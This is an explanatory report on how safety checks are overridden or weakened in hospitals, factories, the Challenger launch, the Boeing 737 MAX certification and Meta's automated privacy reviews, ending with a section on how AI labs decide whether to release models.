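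Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They propose looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing types of alert. If fatigue were the only cause, doctors should override all types at similarly high rates, whereas a high rate for only one type suggests that the alert is flawed or that doctors are misjudging that risk.

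Doctors can be very selective about which warnings they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down the drugs more slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 warnings. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% when the patient had not. Doctors probably gave less weight to a warning about a drug the patient seemed to tolerate. Earlier use is a more specific reason for an override than fatigue, though it doesn't prove that the drug is safe.

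Acceptance would not prove that the alerts protect patients either. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured clinical outcomes. Melissa Baysari, a human factors researcher at the University of Sydney, told Australian Pharmacist that there was limited evidence that alerts change practice or improve outcomes, particularly in hospitals.

### A checklist that people run

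The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, introduced in 2008, depends almost entirely on people, and no software stops the surgeon from operating if the team skips an item. Its 19 items are divided among three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms who the patient is and which operation they need, and later counts the instruments and sponges.

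*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study compared 3,733 patients before the checklist's introduction with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. These are large improvements for a cheap procedure, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during the same period, or the extra attention from being studied, may have contributed.

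Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals that adopted checklists under a provincial policy. They compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving at the first eight hospitals.

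The checklist may have had less to improve in Ontario, where fewer patients died to begin with. Three months may also have been too short for teams to learn to use it well. Or many teams may have completed the form without really doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals had to report their compliance publicly, which gave them a reason to tick every box.

In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 children's operations at an American hospital whose records showed full compliance with the checks before the first cut. No team completed all 13 checks, and the average was four. In *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (2013), Pickering, Robertson and colleagues observed 294 operations. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of them but the final pause in only 9%. When they paused before the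 first cut, they communicated all the required information just over half the time.

This is closer to rubber-stamping than to evasion, since the teams rarely skipped the main pause altogether. As with the copied wristband, the record shows a completed check. The two observational studies make poor execution a plausible explanation for the Ontario result, but they don't prove it, because neither took place there.

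### Bypasses that managers know about

Managers in the German factories often knew about the bypasses. Companies tolerated the bypass in nearly 60% of the cases that Apfeld and colleagues examined, and expected operators to do it in 14%. In the 2020–2022 survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass, while only 16.9% could rule it out.

Managers' tolerance of bypassing was also associated with more bypassing and more accidents. Where managers tolerated it, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by a bypass, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. DGUV takes this as evidence of managers' influence, which is plausible, but some respondents supervised several companies, and people who supervise more companies are more likely to have come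 across both a tolerant manager and an accident.

Hospital managers also knew that staff worked around the scanners. Koppel and colleagues write that the committees responsible for the scanners routinely discussed workarounds, and that the manufacturers knew of many. Yet staff often took the blame for breaking the rules. An organisation that demands speed, supplies equipment that slows people down and overlooks the resulting shortcuts has in effect accepted a risk without recording who accepted it or what should replace the lost protection.

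### Workarounds that help

A workaround can also be the safer choice. Koppel and colleagues describe nurses who gave urgently needed drugs without scanning first, and others who skipped the scan because reaching the wristband would have woken the patient. In other cases the nurse was right but the software was not set up for the situation. If a patient needs 4 mg of morphine and the pharmacy supplies only 10 mg syringes, scanning the syringe sets off an overdose alert even though the nurse intends to give only 4 mg. Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and that repeating the rules may not reduce them.

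Overrides can also show what needs repair. Repeated battery failures led one group of hospitals to replace the batteries in all its machines, and manufacturers changed some of their equipment and software after hearing the researchers' findings. A hospital that punished every override would probably hear about fewer of these faults, because nurses could turn to workarounds that leave no trace.

But a good reason for a bypass applies only to the task that required it. An operator may need the guard open to set up a machine, and the risk may be acceptable while the machine runs slowly. In about 69% of the German cases in which someone had bypassed a device for a particular task, nobody restored the device for automatic production, although doing so would usually have been quick.

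## Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

In factories and hospitals, the people doing the work were usually the ones who evaded controls. In the space shuttle Challenger and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, by contrast, some engineers raised the alarm, but the shuttle and the airliner still passed formal review. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

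### How NASA approved a launch

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes NASA's flight readiness review, which had four levels. The companies that built the shuttle's parts first certified in writing that each part was ready. NASA's project managers for those parts reviewed the certificates, and then Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, reviewed them too. Jesse Moore, a senior official at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch. A management team met the day before launch to deal with anything new.

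Each level relied on what the level below reported, and the lower levels reported little about the O-rings. These rubber rings, fitted in pairs, sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. On some earlier flights, hot gas had burned away part of a ring or leaked past it. Since 1982, NASA had classed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a ring failed on one flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager responsible for the boosters, waived it six times in a row.

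The procedure allowed waivers, so a waiver counts as an override, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. The booster project also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich no anomaly reports about it. The paperwork certifying Challenger for launch did not mention the O-ring problem.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. They raised their concerns with NASA in a call at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a NASA deputy manager, thought they were recommending a delay and that Aldrich should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

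A longer call began at about 8:45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal the joint. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack rather than a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the second ring to work. The worst leak so far had occurred on the coldest launch, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but when NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he could not. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F.

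Mulloy rejected the reasoning. NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, and he objected to creating one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said that such a limit might keep the shuttle from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed,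 and nobody spoke.

The managers argued that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. The second argument relied on a backup, but NASA had classified the joint as having none. It also did not address Boisjoly's point about timing.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "the roles kind of switched", and the company had to prove that the motor would fail. No engineer could have proved that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out during the hearings that five of the six joints did not fail even in the cold. If each joint had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing the shuttle would have been about 26%, but a prediction that any particular joint would fail would probably have been wrong.

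About fifteen minutes after the call ended, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the weather facing the booster recovery ships. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his level. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### Did managers override the engineers, or follow the rules?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management went against its engineers' views and reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall", the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

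The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first published in 1996), which traces the problem back to the 1970s and calls it the "normalization of deviance". A flight would return with unexpected damage to a ring. Engineers would study it, conclude that the risk was acceptable and recommend flying again. The next time, they would compare the damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed for no damage. The accepted risk grew without anyone deciding that it should. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* states that "every prescribed procedure was followed and every box checked." According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, Vaughan found that no one knowingly gambled with lives.

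The testimony supports much of this. Mulloy's group believed the joint had ample margin, and even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, despite the erosion. He objected to flying outside the temperature range in which the rings had worked. But he had earlier written a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, warning that without urgent action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". So some people at Thiokol did understand that lives were at risk.

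The claim that everyone followed the rules is also open to dispute. Aldrich testified that the programme required managers to bring critical problems to him. Mulloy and Reinartz did not think they were breaking this rule, because they did not consider the problem critical. The rule let people who had grown used to the problem decide whether to report it to anyone else.

Vaughan's account mainly explains why a warning about the O-rings sounded weak by 1986, while the commission's mainly explains how a recommendation not to launch became a recommendation to launch in half an hour. The evidence is strong that managers overrode their engineers, but not that they knowingly took a risk they thought was unacceptable. Replacing the managers would therefore not have fully fixed the problem, because their successors would have inherited the same standard for acceptable damage. Vaughan's later preface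 describes similar decision-making before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, one of its vice presidents led the group. The representatives were supposed to put the FAA's interests first, but Boeing paid them and managed their work.

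The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

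The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the software got through certification:

- **November 2012:** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
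- **June 2013:** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed.
- **December 2015:** A representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- **March 2016:** Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Boeing did not then reassess what would happen if the system failed. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.
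- **June 2016:** After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and the way MCAS fought the pilot. Colleagues discounted them, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

Some important information did not reach senior people at Boeing either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond.

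### Pressure and silence

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

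In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel of aviation authorities also criticised undue pressure on these employees. The survey does not show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it to the FAA, though Boeing was not required to share the result. They may have kept quiet out of fear, but they may also have believed colleagues who thought the design was safe, or seen no duty to report the test.

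The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report and used strong language about Boeing, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records. The Transportation Department's internal watchdog, DOT OIG, reached a compatible conclusion in 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. DOT OIG also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough.

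The FAA's own staff also faced pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favor, including on lightning protection for the 787. Taking certification work back from Boeing would not remove the problem if FAA managers can still overrule the experts in this way.

### Reforms and their state in 2026

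Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegated staff, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Under the earlier rules, Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure, about the same amount as the discount it would have owed Southwest on a single aircraft.

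The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that DOT OIG made in 2021, but the federal oversight website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule for certifying changed versions of old aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology, which was a central problem with MCAS. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024) also criticised how the FAA handled allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories.

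The best-known recent change concerns the final check on each finished aircraft, which is separate from approval of the design. The FAA took this check away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and the FAA began doing the check in alternate weeks in September 2025. In July 2026 the FAA returned the check to Boeing for all aircraft of both types, saying that the two sets of inspectors had produced similar findings.

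Taking turns was a useful test because, if Boeing's inspectors had been approving aircraft that the FAA's would have stopped, the findings should have differed from one week to the next. However, Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare the results, so the test is weaker evidence of what they will do now that the comparison has ended. It also didn't measure whether delegated staff would speak up about a dangerous design.

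The MAX-7 is a better guide for design. The FAA certified this smaller version in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, the areas in which it had misunderstood MCAS. In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

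### Evasion, pressure and withheld information

People often describe both disasters as cases of a company getting round its reviewers, but that description covers three different failures.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: the work avoids a review or gets a lighter one | Boeing's plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system | Let the reviewer decide what counts as new |
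| Pressure: the reviewer knows of the problem but has a reason to approve | Lund's change of position at Thiokol | Make the reviewer's job and pay independent of the schedule, and protect objectors |
| Withheld information: the reviewer never hears of the problem | The ten-second test, or Thiokol's objections to the launch | Require disclosure, and give reviewers direct access to test results and to the engineers |

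A remedy for one of these failures may not prevent another. Lund had all his engineers' evidence when he changed his mind, so a duty to disclose would not have helped him. The FAA officials who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know about the redesign, so they could have made the same mistake even if they had been completely independent. In the records, an approval like theirs looks the same as rubber-stamping by a change advisory board, although they may have carefully examined everything they had.

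Only the plan to relabel MCAS resembles the evasion that people attribute to engineers, and it served a company goal. Boisjoly and the representatives who questioned MCAS were trying to make the review stricter. They either had no way to take their objections past the managers who had rejected them or did not use one. Boisjoly stayed silent when Reinartz asked for comments because he accepted that the decision belonged to management.

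### Could an automated check have caught either fault?

NASA used launch commit criteria, a list of measurable limits that officials checked before each launch. None covered the temperature of the booster joints. On the morning of the Challenger launch, an inspection crew measured about 25°F (−4°C) on the left booster and 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right one. The crew did not report the readings, because no limit applied to them. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if the list had included a 53°F limit.

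A computer could easily have enforced that limit, but someone had to set it first, and Mulloy opposed doing so. He could also have tried to waive the limit, as he had waived the launch constraint, unless the computer enforced it with a hard block.

A more general check could have flagged any reading outside the range of earlier flights, without anyone having to understand O-rings, but it would have raised false alarms. After 24 flights, the 25th has a 1 in 25 chance of setting a new low on any given measurement by luck alone, and the same chance of a new high. With 50 unrelated measurements, officials would see about four flags per launch and might soon treat them as normal. A simpler improvement would have been to send Aldrich a report automatically whenever inspectors recorded O-ring erosion. Mulloy's project could not then have kept the problem from him by deciding it was not an anomaly.

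The most useful check for MCAS would have worked like the GitHub setting that cancels an approval when the code changes. When engineers gave MCAS more power, Boeing's certification software could have cancelled the old safety assessment and blocked approval until someone completed a new one, though it could not have checked whether the new assessment was any good.

A simulation could have fed MCAS a false sensor reading and shown it repeatedly pushing the nose down. But whether the design passed would have depended on how quickly the simulated pilot reacted. It might have passed with a four-second response time but should have failed with a ten-second one. People would have had to choose that response time, and they can be pressured too. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification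 after the crashes.

Another fault on the MAX was much better suited to automated testing. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software linked it to an optional display, so more than 80% of the aircraft had no working alert. A test that simulated conflicting readings with and without the display would have found this. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing tested the software in 2015 and missed the fault. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, but an authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and the company did not tell the FAA or its customers. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with an alert it knew did not work.

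## Meta's move from human risk review to automated decisions

In 2025 Meta began to replace human review of new products with an automated process for most projects. Google, by contrast, kept its human reviewers when it added automated checks of its code. Meta used its process to decide questions such as whether a feature invades users' privacy or endangers children, which are harder to turn into rules than most coding mistakes.

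### The review that the settlement required

The privacy part of Meta's review comes from a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. In 2019 the government accused Meta, then called Facebook, of violating an earlier privacy order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules.

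The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. Meta must also record the outcome, which may be approval, approval on condition that the team adds safeguards, or rejection.

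Riskier projects, such as products for children, products that handle health or financial information, and material changes in how the company uses or shares data, also need a written report. The report must list any known safeguards the company decided against and why. Every quarter, an independent assessor and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, receive these reports and a list of all the review decisions. Zuckerberg must also certify that the company is complying, which according to the FTC exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

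The order specifies what a review must cover but doesn't say that a person must carry out every review. It also requires the company to adjust its privacy programme when more efficient technology becomes available. Automation therefore doesn't seem to violate the settlement in itself, but an automated decision that omitted a required assessment would.

For years, people did most of this work. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* describes a team of privacy experts from several departments who evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. If the product team disagreed, the dispute went to senior managers and ultimately to Zuckerberg. Software later checked that engineers had built the safeguards they had agreed to. The process covered about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Meta had already begun to automate parts of it using past reviews of similar projects.

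### Instant decisions

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, used internal documents to describe a much larger change. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it went out to users. Under the new system, a product team would complete a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team itself would confirm that it had met them. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk or those whose teams wanted advice.

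Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people had written the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the software applied them. The software would send a project to a person if it flagged a problem or had no rule for the case. But he confirmed that product teams would fill in a questionnaire, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

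The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A project can be low-risk even in a sensitive area like youth protection, such as a new font on teenagers' profile pages, and people can write every rule without reviewing individual projects. The harder question is who decides that a project is low-risk. According to Allyn and Bond, the teams building the products would decide whether to seek a manual review.

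Several current and former employees objected to the change. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger supported some automation, but said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected that launching products faster and with less scrutiny would cause more harm. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders regularly find problems in Meta's new products that the company should have taken more seriously.

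The new process was only weeks old, so these are informed predictions rather than evidence that it failed. Meta says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams. That does not contradict Krieger, because a team can be judged on privacy and still gain more from launching on time.

### How one wrong answer avoids a review

Suppose an app already records its users' locations to label their photos, and a team wants to use the same data to suggest new friends who often visit the same places. In this invented example, the questionnaire has three questions, and the project goes to a human reviewer if the team answers "yes" to any of them.

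| Question | Team's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature collect a new kind of data? | No | No, because the app already records location |
| Is it designed for children? | No | No, because it is for all users |
| Does it materially change how the app uses or shares data? | No | Yes, because the app will now use location to introduce strangers |

The software approves the feature provided that the team tells users about it and deletes location records after 30 days. The team does both and launches the feature. The app then suggests a 14-year-old girl to a man who spends his afternoons outside her school. A human reviewer might have foreseen this, but none reviewed the project. Because of the third answer, the team also didn't have to write the report that the settlement requires for a material change in the use of data.

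The team may have answered honestly, since it collected nothing new and may have thought that nothing important had changed. The software applied its rules correctly, and the records show a compliant launch. The team's own label determined how much scrutiny the work received, as with an "emergency" change at a bank.

Human reviewers also relied on what product teams told them, so the old process had some of the same weakness. But a reviewer who read "suggests friends using location" could ask who would see the suggestions, while a fixed questionnaire contains only the questions its writers thought of. The Royal Bank of Canada's risk questionnaire, which also relied on self-description, missed most of the dangerous changes.

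Audits can find wrong answers, but a small random audit may miss them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 launches need a human review. If the teams classify 90 of those correctly, the other ten join 900 harmless projects on the automatic route. An auditor who examines 50 of these 910 projects at random has a 57% chance of finding none of the ten. Concentrating on projects that involve location, children or health, whatever the team said about the risk, would be more efficient. The auditor would also need to compare the answers with the finished product, because rerunning the rules on the same answers would produce the same decision.

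The settlement gives the independent assessor a basis for checking the automated approvals, because the assessor must examine evidence for itself and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. It could send a sample of automatically approved projects to experienced reviewers without telling them the software's decision, and count how often they disagreed with the approval.

Meta could also use checks that don't depend on a questionnaire. Its engineers have built Policy Zones, a system that limits data to permitted purposes as programs run. If somebody had labelled the location records "photo labels only", such a system could have blocked the friend suggestions whatever the team wrote on the form. Google's automated launch reviews have a similar advantage, because software can verify whether a product uses the secure frameworks. But someone still has to choose the permitted purposes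 in Policy Zones, and a team could ask for a broader label.

### What product teams made of earlier reviews

Interviews at other technology companies suggest that honest misclassification is a realistic worry. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed scores of people in the technology industry and found that companies often turned privacy law into paperwork that did little to change their products' design. In earlier interviews for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he found that engineers tended to understand privacy narrowly, for instance as keeping data secure or giving users notice. An engineer who understands privacy this way could easily answer "no" to the third question in the example, since the location records are secure and the app tells users about the feature.

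Staff who work on the ethics of AI describe similar obstacles. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that many organisations acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues drew on interviews with about two dozen technology workers, who struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Their work was hard to express in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also separated them from contacts they relied on, and people who raised concerns took a personal risk.

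Most of this is evidence that reviewers had little influence, rather than that teams evaded them. Teams have little need to avoid reviewers who have little say over their product. The interviews also rely heavily on people whose job was to promote privacy or ethics, and who may notice resistance more than cooperation. The interviews can't show how often teams hid or misdescribed projects, but they are a reason not to assume that human review worked well before Meta automated it.

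The FTC had its own doubts about Meta's earlier reviews. Its 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* cites the assessor's first report, which covered the six months to April 2021. The assessor found that the foundations of an effective privacy programme were in place but that substantial work remained. The FTC concluded that the number of gaps and the seriousness of the worst ones posed a substantial risk to the public. It redacted the details about privacy review in the published version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were careless, overworked or badly informed.

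According to the same document, Facebook promised parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. But from June 2018 to July 2019, the Android version did not check whether all the members of a new group chat were approved to talk to each other. A questionnaire or committee would probably have missed this error because the plan stated the right rule. An automated test that tried to put two unapproved contacts into the same chat could have exposed it.

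### The case for automation

Meta makes its fullest argument in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of the paperwork and in most cases does a "first pass". Experts then check the AI's accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems.

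Teams have less reason to avoid a faster review. Protti says the software can also point out problems while engineers are still writing the code, and early warnings worked well for Facebook's Infer.

Automated decisions are also more consistent. Two reviewers may treat similar features differently, or one may forget a requirement that applies in only one country. Software can check every project against the same list of laws and apply a new rule everywhere at once. But a mistake in a rule affects every project the rule covers, while a reviewer's mistake may affect only one.

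Automation could also give people more time for difficult cases. If Meta automated 90% of 1,400 monthly reviews, 140 would remain, and the same number of reviewers could spend ten times as long on each. Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) that companies' spending on privacy staff had not come close to keeping up with the growth and pace of their business. A reviewer with too many projects may approve them unread, and an automated check that applies even simple rules could be better than that.

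Using AI to complete forms might also reduce the problem of self-description. Software that reads the code could detect that a friend-suggestion feature uses location records, even if the team didn't mention it, but it would repeat the team's omissions if it read only their proposal. A busy engineer may also accept a pre-filled answer without checking it. Protti gives no error rate for the AI's first pass and does not say what share of its decisions experts check, so his claim that the programme produces "dramatically better outcomes" is hard to assess.

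### Staff cuts, regulators and courts

In October 2025 Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, rather than keeping all its reviewers for the difficult cases. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Protti told staff in a memo that a more automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas". The published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. Meta declined to tell Bloomberg Government how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance, so it is unclear whether the remaining reviewers have more time for each case.

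Bloomberg Government also found little precedent for how regulators treat automated tools at a company under this kind of settlement. Stacey Brandenburg, a privacy lawyer it interviewed, expected the company to remain responsible for any mistakes, even if it bought the tool from a vendor.

In November 2025, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the FTC and the financial regulator, asking them to investigate fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2025). They also briefly criticised the company for cutting safety staff, including those who worked on reviews that the FTC requires.

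No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the automated reviews themselves. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for more transparency and independent oversight as Meta gives AI a larger role in moderating users' posts, but it doesn't address product launches. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that this was for misleading the public about its privacy practices.

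The dispute that could most directly affect Meta's reviews began before the company automated them. In its 2023 order, the FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the independent assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The assessor could then hold up any launch, including those the software had approved. Meta has challenged the FTC's authority to change the settlement. In November 2026 its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that only the court has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. A ruling on that point would determine who can change the settlement, but not whether an instant decision counts as a privacy review.

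## Release decisions under AI labs' safety policies

Meta now lets software approve many routine launches, but at the leading AI labs, senior executives still decide whether to release a new model, using automated tests and written reports. Unlike the programmers, nurses and machine operators in the earlier cases, these executives also have a say in changing the policy they are supposed to follow.

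### How Anthropic decides

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than for each model. Anthropic's experts test what the models can do and how they behave, for example whether a model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon. They then describe the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues look for gaps in the draft.

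Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, normally receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

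When Anthropic releases a model between two Risk Reports, it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly more capable, much as a bank's engineers decide whether a change is "major".

No test score in Anthropic's policy automatically blocks a release. The company says it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low. Departing from a safeguard described in a Risk Report doesn't require a formal exemption either. Anthropic promises to keep to the description or report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report. This is similar to a logged override, but outsiders may not see the entry for months.

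### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a danger level. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. One example of Critical capability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

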